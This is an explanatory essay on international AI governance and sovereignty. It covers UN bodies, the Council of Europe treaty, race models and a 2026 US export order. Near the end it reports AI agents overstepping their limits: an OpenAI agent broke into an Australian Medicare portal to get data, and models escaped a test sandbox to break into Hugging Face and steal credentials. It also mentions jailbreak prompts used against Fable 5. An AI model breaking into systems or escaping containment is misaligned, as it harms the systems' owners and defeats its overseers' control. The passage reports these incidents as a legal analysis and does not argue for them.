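# Whether international institutions and state sovereignty must change to govern advanced AI

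## What is state sovereignty, and what can today's international bodies do about AI?

International AI governance is the set of treaties, declarations and organisations through which governments try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first legally binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Both efforts rest on a much older order, in which nearly two hundred states each govern their own territory and take on outside obligations mainly by agreeing to them. There is dispute over whether that order can govern very capable AI and, if it cannot, how much of it would have to change. The dispute depends heavily on how one defines sovereignty and on what existing bodies are already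 allowed to do.

*Advanced AI* here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that skilled people do, or more, including research on AI itself. The systems of 2026 were partway there. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, describes systems that reason at an expert level in mathematics and science, write working computer code, and have useful applications in many fields, including AI development. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months, which is a three- to eightfold increase each year. The report forecasts that, if this trend continues, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal using tools) will soon complete tasks that take a programmer days or weeks. It also lists weaknesses, such as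 factual errors, uneven reliability and trouble with complex projects of many steps. At the pace it reports, a description written in July would already understate the abilities of systems in late 2026.

### Sovereignty in the UN Charter

*State sovereignty* means a state's recognised authority over its own territory and people, which no outside power is entitled to overrule. The United Nations (UN) Charter, its founding treaty, protects that authority in three provisions of Article 2. Article 2(1) bases the UN on the "sovereign equality" of its members, which is why each has one vote in the General Assembly, regardless of size. Article 2(4) prohibits members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state".

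Suppose a company trains a dangerous model in a data centre in its home country, with its government's permission. This appears to be a domestic matter, in which the UN has no general right to intervene. A neighbouring state may not bomb the data centre either, unless it is defending itself against an armed attack. But the UN Charter doesn't list which matters are domestic, and a state that has joined a treaty on a subject can hardly claim that the subject is purely domestic. Article 2(7) also makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace.

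In ordinary use the word "sovereignty" covers several things at once. The political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four of them:

- *International legal sovereignty* is recognition by other states, which allows a government to make treaties.
- *Vattelian sovereignty*, after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, is the absence of any outside authority inside the state's borders.
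- *Domestic sovereignty* is the existence of an authority within the state that can effectively regulate what people do there.
- *Interdependence sovereignty* is the practical ability to control what crosses the border, whether goods, money, people, ideas or diseases.

A state can have some of these without the rest. Taiwan has three of the four. Its government runs the island, polices its borders and answers to no foreign authority, but most states do not recognise it. Krasner, quoted by Vincent Wang in *Taiwan's Participation in International Organizations*, says such a state can have "Westphalian sovereignty, but not international legal sovereignty" ("Westphalian" was his earlier word for "Vattelian").

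Members of the European Union made a different exchange, one more directly relevant to AI. They used their treaty-making power to create a common court and other shared institutions with authority inside their own borders. In doing so, they exercised their international legal sovereignty to give up some Vattelian sovereignty, and they were still recognised as states. A treaty that let foreign inspectors into data centres would involve the same kind of exchange. A state's *sovereignty cost* is the freedom of decision it gives up in such a bargain by accepting a rule, an inspection or an outside decision.

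If AI forced states to compromise their sovereignty, it would not be the first time. Krasner shows that every major peace treaty since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 has compromised the sovereign state model in some way. The rule against meddling in other states' affairs dates only from the later eighteenth century, and the United States did not formally accept it until the 1930s. Some compromises were voluntary. Rulers signed human-rights accords that did not make their conduct depend on anyone else's, or they made contracts in which each accepted limits so long as the others did. Other compromises were coerced or imposed. But many of Krasner's cases of lost autonomy concern weak states, such as Balkan governments supervised by foreign bondholders or eastern European ones under Soviet control. His history does not show that the strongest states, where most advanced AI comes from, will let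 their own sovereignty be compromised.

### How a state comes under an obligation

The ordinary route is a treaty, which a state usually joins in two steps. It signs to express support, then ratifies to become a party, which often requires a vote in parliament. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian report on the European AI treaty, points out that even signatories that have not ratified must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that neither signs nor ratifies has no obligations under the treaty.

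Custom is the other general source of obligation. A customary rule forms when states widely follow a practice because they regard it as law. States do not have to sign anything, and silence can count as acceptance, but a state that openly and persistently objects while the rule is forming is generally not bound by it. Much of the law on a state's responsibility for harm abroad developed this way. So far, there is very little state practice on advanced AI from which customary rules could form.

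The Security Council can go further than either. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. If it determines under Article 39 that a situation is a threat to the peace, it may order measures short of force under Article 41, including a complete break in trade and communications, and military action under Article 42. Articles 25 and 48 oblige all UN members to carry out its decisions, even those that are not on the Council and opposed the measure, because they accepted this obligation when they joined the UN. Article 39 does not limit threats to the peace to military ones, so the Council could in principle apply it to an AI system or to a state that refused to control one.

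The obstacle is the veto held by the Security Council's five permanent members. Under Article 27(3), a decision of substance needs nine votes and the concurrence of the permanent members, so any one of them can block enforcement against itself or an ally. This exempts the states that matter most for AI. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations report, and the two countries have an estimated 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The veto also limits what the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can achieve. A state must comply with judgments in cases to which it is a party, but if it refuses, the winning side's recourse under Article 94 is to the Security Council.

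### What the AI bodies may do

The UN's AI arrangements all come from the General Assembly, not the Security Council. Every member state sits in the Assembly, where Article 10 of the UN Charter lets members discuss issues and make recommendations.

The Global Digital Compact is an annex to the Pact for the Future, a September 2024 resolution. A negotiating draft of the follow-up text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), describes the Compact as "objectives, principles, commitments and actions" outside the military domain. The commitments are political, so a government that ignores them breaks no treaty. The Compact's most tangible result on AI was a decision to set up two new bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

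The UN General Assembly set out their mandates in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote. The Panel's forty experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from any one country or institution. They review existing research and issue a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may consult outside experts, but they have no right to enter a laboratory, demand data from a company or test a model. They published their first report, a preliminary one, in July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) announced a comprehensive one for 2027.

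The Panel's first report is valuable because it represents a broad consensus among members who include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, on a subject where governments lack a shared understanding of the facts. But the report is also good evidence of the Panel's limits. Its members found that most countries lack the expertise to assess *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time, and that most UN members depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. They wrote that the institutions that might supply independent assessments "remain embryonic". Because the Panel works from published research, it has to rely on what developers and outside testers choose to release.

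The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts up to two days. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each ends with a summary by the two co-chairs. The New York meeting comes closest to negotiation, because its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities and contribute the results to a review of the Compact. At that review, the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. Both cover only non-military AI, which leaves a large gap because the same model can write commercial software and assist in a cyberattack.

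The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it once it is in force. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess and reduce risks, ensure people can complain to an authority when AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The Tech Policy Press article *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* presented such instruments as the legal grounding that a "largely non-binding" UN resolution cannot give.

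That description is fair for human rights in everyday uses of AI, but it overstates what the convention does about advanced AI. Council of Europe members left national defence out of the convention, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights or democracy. A developer could therefore train a frontier model and study it in-house for months before the convention applied to it. For private companies that do not act for a public authority, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations listed under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway and the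 European Union will apply the obligations, while Ukraine opted for other measures.

Supervision is mostly domestic. Each party must set up an independent body with the powers and resources to check compliance. Internationally, each state reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* criticises the conference for having no fixed timetable and the reports for having no common template, which leaves much of their content to the state that writes them. The conference may recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes, but Portfolio notes that it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

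The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from member states of the Council of Europe. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. The only ratification, recorded on 15 May 2026, came from the European Union, which is not a member state (Council of Europe, 2026). Even if four more signatories ratified in October 2026, the convention would take effect no earlier than February 2027. In an analysis reported by Portfolio, the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls it "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain credit for signing and do not yet have to change much at home.

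| Body or instrument | Can it bind states? | Can it inspect? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact | No, its commitments are political | No | No |
| Scientific Panel | No, its reports are non-prescriptive | No, it reviews existing research | No |
| Global Dialogue | No, it produces a co-chairs' summary | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, the parties, once it is in force | No, each party oversees itself | No |
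| UN Security Council | Yes, all UN members, subject to the veto | It may investigate disputes and dangerous situations | Yes, by sanctions or force, subject to the veto |

The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement powers than any of the AI bodies in the table. According to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*, the Union's AI Office oversees the providers of general-purpose models, who must document technical details for regulators and face fines set as a share of worldwide turnover. Foreign developers must follow these rules to sell in the European market. But the Act regulates companies and gives the Union no say over what another government builds for itself. It was possible only because the member states had already given up some sovereignty to common institutions.

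### Three degrees of change

"Must sovereignty change?" has no single answer, because people who ask it have very different reforms in mind.

The smallest change is to work with *existing rules*, making better use of current laws and institutions. Governments could ratify the Council of Europe convention, give the Panel more money and staff, or bring an AI emergency before the Security Council. No state's sovereignty would change, since states would only be using powers and honouring duties they had already accepted.

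A *consent-based institution* is a new body whose powers bind only the states that join it, such as an AI agency created by treaty with its own inspectors. Whether it reduces state sovereignty depends on which of Krasner's kinds of sovereignty is meant. Members keep their full international legal sovereignty, because joining is an exercise of it, but they give up some Vattelian sovereignty each time they admit an inspector. Even if they give up a lot, the institution still rests on consent. The drawback of consent also remains, because a state that doesn't join has no duties under the treaty.

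A body with *binding authority* is entitled to overrule a state against its will, so creating one would change sovereignty in the full sense. The Security Council already has such authority over the 188 UN members without a veto, and the European Union can outvote a member government, which must then comply or leave the Union. Both arrangements began with consent, so the boundary between binding authority and a consent-based institution is not sharp. Neither is a precedent for a body that could overrule the United States or China, and those two would first have to agree to create it.

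## Why might an order of sovereign states fail to govern advanced AI?

Governments would have little reason to give up sovereignty over AI if they could manage its dangers with the powers they already have. Advocates of a new institution, or a body with binding authority, therefore have to show that something goes wrong when each state decides for itself. They usually give one of four reasons. States may race each other and neglect safety. Technology may give small groups the means to devastate the world from places where nobody can stop them. AI may change faster than states can make treaties. Power over AI may pass to a few companies and the states that host them, leaving most governments with little to decide. These arguments have different premises and support different reforms, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

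### Racing between states

According to the racing argument, states will race to develop advanced AI even if each would prefer a world in which nobody did. The argument has three premises: each state does better by developing AI quickly, whatever its rivals do; when every state does this, they all take more risks and end up worse off than if they had all held back; and no authority above them can make them hold back.

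A two-player game makes the reasoning exact. Suppose two states each choose either to *pace* AI development, going slowly enough to test every system, or to *race*. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state, with State A's payoff first.

| | State B paces | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so racing is the dominant strategy for both. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

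Suppose a treaty punishes racing. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a racing state and *F* the penalty for being caught. Racing then yields 4 − *pF* on average against a state that paces, and 2 − *pF* against one that races. Pacing dominates only if *pF* is greater than 1. If the chance of detection is one half, the penalty must exceed 2. If it is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 10, which is more than any outcome in the table is worth. Without inspections or penalties, *pF* is zero and racing still dominates, even if both states have promised to pace.

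States also deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can partly substitute for a penalty. Suppose each state paces until it sees the other race, and then races in every later round. A state that races first gets 4 once and 2 in each round after that, while a state that keeps pacing gets 3 every time. Pacing is at least as good if the state values each round at least half as much as the one before. But the threat works only if later rounds matter. A state that expects one burst of racing to give it a permanent lead has no reason to fear retaliation.

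The weakest part of the argument is the payoffs, which are assumptions. A government might think that racing alone is dangerous even for the winner, because a badly tested system could cause a disaster at home. Its payoffs might then look like this:

| | State B paces | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A paces | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is an *assurance game*. A does best by matching B, whether B paces or races, so both pacing and both racing are stable. With enough trust and information, the states can reach the better outcome, in which both pace, without any penalty for racing. With these numbers, a state should pace if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pace. The required trust rises with the harm a state would suffer if it were wrong. If a state that paced alone lost its security, and that outcome was worth −5 instead of 1, it would need to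 be more than 87.5% confident that its rival would pace.

A treaty can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the treaty penalizes a state only for racing while the other paces, and *pF* is greater than 1, each state will pace as long as it expects the other to.

To tell whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, we need evidence of what a government would do if it had good proof that its rival had slowed down. It would press ahead in a prisoner's dilemma but slow down in an assurance game, where it would also be willing to accept some burdens to get that proof, such as admitting inspectors on equal terms. Observing that two states are racing doesn't distinguish the games, because both racing is a stable outcome in either one. Internal assessments would be better evidence than speeches, because a government that intended to cheat would also say it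 was ready to cooperate. It would also help to know whether officials would rather be the only ones with advanced AI than have nobody rush to build it.

The evidence is thin and mixed. *The AI power paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then led Inflection AI, argues that the United States and China both see AI as a zero-sum game, that each fears the other's lead more than any risk from the technology, and that both would regard a pause as "foolish unilateral disarmament". A zero-sum game would be worse than the prisoner's dilemma, because no agreement could make both sides better off. But we would also expect a distrustful state in an assurance game to fear disarming alone. Bremmer and Suleyman were also interpreting governments from outside, three years before the systems of 2026.

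There has been some pressure in the other direction since then. According to The Standard's *Guterres warns AI power is growing faster than global safeguards*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2026 that a growing number of the people building AI were raising the alarm, some of them calling for a pause. It is still unclear whether governments believe these warnings, but those that did would see less to gain from racing alone, which would move them towards the assurance game.

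### A model in which safety is a matter of degree

Real developers can cut safety by degrees instead of choosing only whether to pace or race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

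Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, the others each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* is 1.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* times *e*. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in that event the cut adds a risk of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if that figure is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

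| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, disaster is more likely with more teams and more enmity, and less likely with a higher µ, which makes skill matter more and recklessness less. Surprisingly, in every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows a rival is close behind, or that it is itself weak, has a reason to take more risks with safety.

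In the assurance game, by contrast, information helps because states learn that a rival is keeping its word. It can do harm if they also learn how close the rival is to winning. An inspector checking for compliance may well reveal the rival's progress too, so an inspection treaty would have to limit what inspectors report.

The model shows which way the risk moves, but its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that the first AI decides everything, that all teams dislike each other equally and that they cannot sign a treaty. The suggested remedies are building trust, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, all of which states could do by consent. The racing argument therefore supports a consent-based institution with inspectors and penalties, provided that the leading states join. It supports binding authority only if one of them refuses and cannot be persuaded.

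### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Racing is a problem among states that can control what happens on their territory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the three authors of the race model, has a broader worry. According to his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, technological progress will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

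- States have limited capacity for *preventive policing*. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for *global governance*, so it cannot reliably solve problems that require states to act together.
- People and states have *diverse motivations*, and at least a few would use a destructive capability if they had it.

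*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* reports that Bostrom uses "devastation" to mean an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an alternative history, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In it, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear research, or try to remove all glass, metal or sources of electricity, but any angry person who had the recipe could still destroy a city. Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities that don't involve a lone attacker. A new weapon might give a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, or a profitable process might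 do terrible damage worldwide without any one state having enough reason to stop it.

This argument applies to AI only if advanced AI will be such a technology or will help people invent one. If so, a single state that fails to police its territory endangers every other state, and its right to be left alone becomes hard to defend. Bremmer and Suleyman reason this way when they write that one malign model could wreak havoc and that AI governance "can have no gaps". A treaty that binds only the states that join it will nearly always have gaps. Of the four arguments, this one comes closest to a case for binding authority.

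The added premise is also the easiest to doubt. Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and points out that relying too heavily on governance is also dangerous. One obvious danger is the surveillance that Bostrom's remedy would require.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform societies because firms, laws and habits adapted slowly. They expect people to stay in control of AI as they have of other technologies. They also oppose nonproliferation policies, which try to limit powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Such policies become harder to enforce as the cost of building a given capability falls, and they concentrate power in organisations whose failure would affect everyone.

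Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. If AI helps criminals find flaws in software, defenders should use it to find and fix those flaws sooner. If it helps someone design a pathogen, governments should strengthen later safeguards against an attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and prepare for outbreaks. National governments can do most of this without giving up any sovereignty.

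Bostrom's defenders can fairly reply that slow adoption by society as a whole does not protect it from a few fast adopters. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but an attacker needs only a working model and a target. Resilience also depends on surviving the attack, and Szilard's imaginary bomb would leave a city no time to adapt. Still, this shows only that resilience would fail against certain weapons, and nobody has shown that AI will put such weapons in ordinary people's hands. The disagreement depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and the answer may differ between software and biology. Bostrom's hypothesis gives little reason to limit sovereignty where defence can keep up, but a much stronger one where it can't.

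### AI may change faster than states can agree

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then face one hard and sometimes irreversible decision after another, for example about new weapons of mass destruction or the legal standing of digital minds. If states also need years to agree on binding rules, those rules will come too late.

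There is good evidence that treaties take years to negotiate and bring into effect. The UN's conference on the law of the sea began in 1973 and produced a convention in 1982, which took effect in 1994. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and took effect in April 1997. The Council of Europe's AI treaty still lacked most of its ratifications twenty-one months after it opened for signature.

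The UN's scientific panel cited a much faster trend in software tasks, with the length of task that AI can complete doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow 11-fold to 64-fold in two years, and about 116-fold to 4,096-fold in four. Nobody knows whether the trend will last, and AI that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. But even the slower rate would make a rule about the abilities of particular models obsolete by the time it took effect.

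Copying shortens the time further. Bremmer and Suleyman observed that open-source teams had matched OpenAI's GPT-3 within three years, using models less than one-sixtieth its size. They expected later models to become freely available two or three years after companies had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. A treaty that takes four years to negotiate could therefore come after the model it was meant to contain had spread around the world.

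States have sometimes made treaties quickly, however. In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text of a partial ban on nuclear tests in under two weeks, and the ban took effect that October. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states agreed on a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents, and it was in force within about six months. Seventeen days after the September 2001 attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council ordered every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime.

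These cases show that acting quickly requires earlier preparation. Talks on the test ban had begun in 1958, the Chernobyl convention drew on existing guidelines, and the Security Council already had its powers. In the two later cases, a shock had also made governments willing to act. With advanced AI, they might not have time to learn from the shock. This favours preparing powers in advance. States could agree once on a procedure and let a technical body update the details, such as which models need testing, without a new treaty each time. They would give up more sovereignty than under an ordinary treaty, since each state would be accepting rules that nobody had yet written.

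The need for speed is a weaker reason for a world authority. A body that had to consult nearly two hundred governments could be slower than any of them acting alone. In an emergency, a single government can act within hours, as the United States did in June 2026. Its action affected people in every country that used the models concerned.

### Power passing to companies and their host states

International law mainly addresses states, but a few companies in very few countries build most frontier models. If control over AI brings power over economies, security and public life, most governments are losing power that treaties among themselves cannot restore.

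Bremmer and Suleyman call the emerging order "technopolar", meaning that technology companies hold the kind of power in their own domains that once belonged to states. They argued in 2023 that, outside China, a few companies decided what AI models could do, who could use them and where, regardless of what officials in Brussels or Washington did. They propose including technology companies in international summits and having them sign AI agreements, though without the full rights of states. This would change the current order, in which normally only states and their organisations make treaties.

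Guterres gave a similar diagnosis on 23 November 2026 at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. According to the news agency dpa-AFX, he said that AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind". He said that power had once shifted between countries but was now moving from states and governing institutions to a small number of companies and people. The institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for this, he said. He also warned that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into a weapon.

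His proposal was modest compared with the problem he described. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that he wanted compatible national approaches to AI safety rather than a single model for all, and that the summit ended with a political appeal but no agreement. Compatible national rules would help with testing and accident reporting, but they would return little power to a government that has no frontier developer on its territory.

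In *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024), the political scientist Swati Srivastava and the public-policy scholar Justin Bullock argue that public and private power become entangled, rather than companies taking the place of states. States seek sovereignty *over* AI by regulating companies, and sovereignty *through* AI by relying on those companies for chips, models and expertise. States and companies therefore cooperate and struggle at the same time. On this view, the question is which states can command the companies rather than merely buy from them.

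### The export directive of June 2026

A dispute between the United States government and Anthropic, an American AI developer, tested both views. On 9 June 2026, the company released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order.

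The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required the company to get a licence before supplying either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person, wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order covered even its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

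The government was reacting to research at Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, leading the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted Fable 5 back on sale. But if the finding is right, it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about nonproliferation, because an attacker could have used another model while Fable 5 was offline.

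The shutdown was brief. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users around the world regained Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, to share information about ways around its safeguards and to set aside staff and compute for joint work.

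The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology. It had also long held that remote access to software was not an export unless the underlying code or technology was transferred. Part of the order relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order, but could do so only in an American court, under American law.

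This episode counts against the strongest version of the technopolar thesis, because a company valued at over $900 billion withdrew its best products within hours of a government order. It fits Srivastava and Bullock's account better, since the state commanded the company, then negotiated with it, and gained closer access to its technology.

The result was worse for other governments than either account suggests. Their hospitals, universities and firms lost the models because of a decision in which they had no part. The United States needed only its sovereignty over a company at home to make that decision, and did not enter their territory or claim authority over their laws. None of the UN's AI bodies had the power to hear a complaint. In Krasner's terms, other states kept their legal and Vattelian sovereignty but lacked control over whether an important service crossed their borders.

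IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, spoke of a "kill switch" that threatened work in mathematics and the sciences. According to Berliner Zeitung, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at Bridgetown that a country buying an AI system should be able, as a condition of the purchase, to turn it off.

The nineteen-day interruption was limited in scope, since Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed online. A government that sees a danger in a product also has good reason to act before consulting other countries. The European Union has some power too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that the Union's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models under published legal powers, whereas an American executive order of 2 June set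 up early government access based on a classified threshold. But while a regulator can keep a foreign model out of its market, it cannot make another state keep supplying one.

A government that wants a secure supply of AI can seek a treaty guaranteeing access or build its own. According to RUSI, the cut-off strengthened the case for building. Industrial partners in Britain have announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model, the European Commission has proposed more computing infrastructure, and Singapore has based its national programme on Qwen, an open model from China. These are ordinary uses of sovereignty, and they make each country less dependent on decisions in Washington. But if several of these projects reached the frontier, they would also add teams to the race, which usually makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

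## Does existing international law already cover harm done by AI across borders?

Many international lawyers dispute the claim that present law falls short, which all the arguments for a new order assume. According to *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, they reason that much of international law consists of broad principles that don't depend on any particular technology, so AI is already subject to them. On this view, governments need to clarify how the principles apply, which they can do without founding new bodies. States took the same approach to submarine warfare and cyberwar, with mixed success. This argument supports relying on existing rules, the smallest of the three degrees of change.

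Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said in an October 2026 interview with the Russian newspaper Kommersant (Balasyan, *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе*, 2026) that most of the necessary law already exists, including humanitarian law, human rights law and environmental obligations, and that the task is to connect it to AI. But he did not rule out new binding obligations in particular areas, such as autonomous weapons. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a group of government experts had already affirmed in 2022 that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving such weapons.

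Even if everyone agrees that international law applies, it is less clear what the law requires when an AI agent causes harm that nobody ordered. Two incidents in 2026 raised this question.

### Two break-ins

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on Australian medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. The agent then broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached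 patient records.

*When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. The company emailed its notice to a mailbox for public tip-offs, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

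The other incident began when OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the filters that normally block such attacks and confined the models to a *sandbox*, a closed test environment. The only way out was a utility for installing software. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* recounts how the models exploited an unknown flaw in that utility, reached a machine with internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. There they collected passwords and access keys and spread through several internal systems over a weekend in July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later.

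### Was either break-in the act of a state?

Under Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts. International courts treat many of its articles as statements of customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

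Conduct is attributable to a state if it comes from:

- an organ of the state, such as a ministry or an army (Article 4)
- a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it acts in that capacity (Article 5)
- private persons acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8)
- anyone else, if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own (Article 11).

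Neither break-in was an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and it was running its own tests. The US government licenses, regulates and buys from many companies without directing what they do. In a 1986 case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels but was not responsible for everything they did, because it had not been shown to have effective control of the operations in question. Hosting OpenAI falls far short of effective control, and the US government has not adopted either break-in as its own.

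The answer would probably be different if a government had been running the agent. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that existing law is a sound basis for governing AI agents, but its concession that agents' actions "are not directly attributable to a state" is too broad. When a ministry uses an agent, the ministry's conduct is the state's conduct. Under Article 7, a state is also responsible for its organs when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. An AI agent is not an organ or a person, so a court would have to treat it as the officials' tool or extend Article 7 by analogy. Either way, it would be odd if a state could escape responsibility by showing that its software had not followed instructions.

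### Sovereignty and non-intervention

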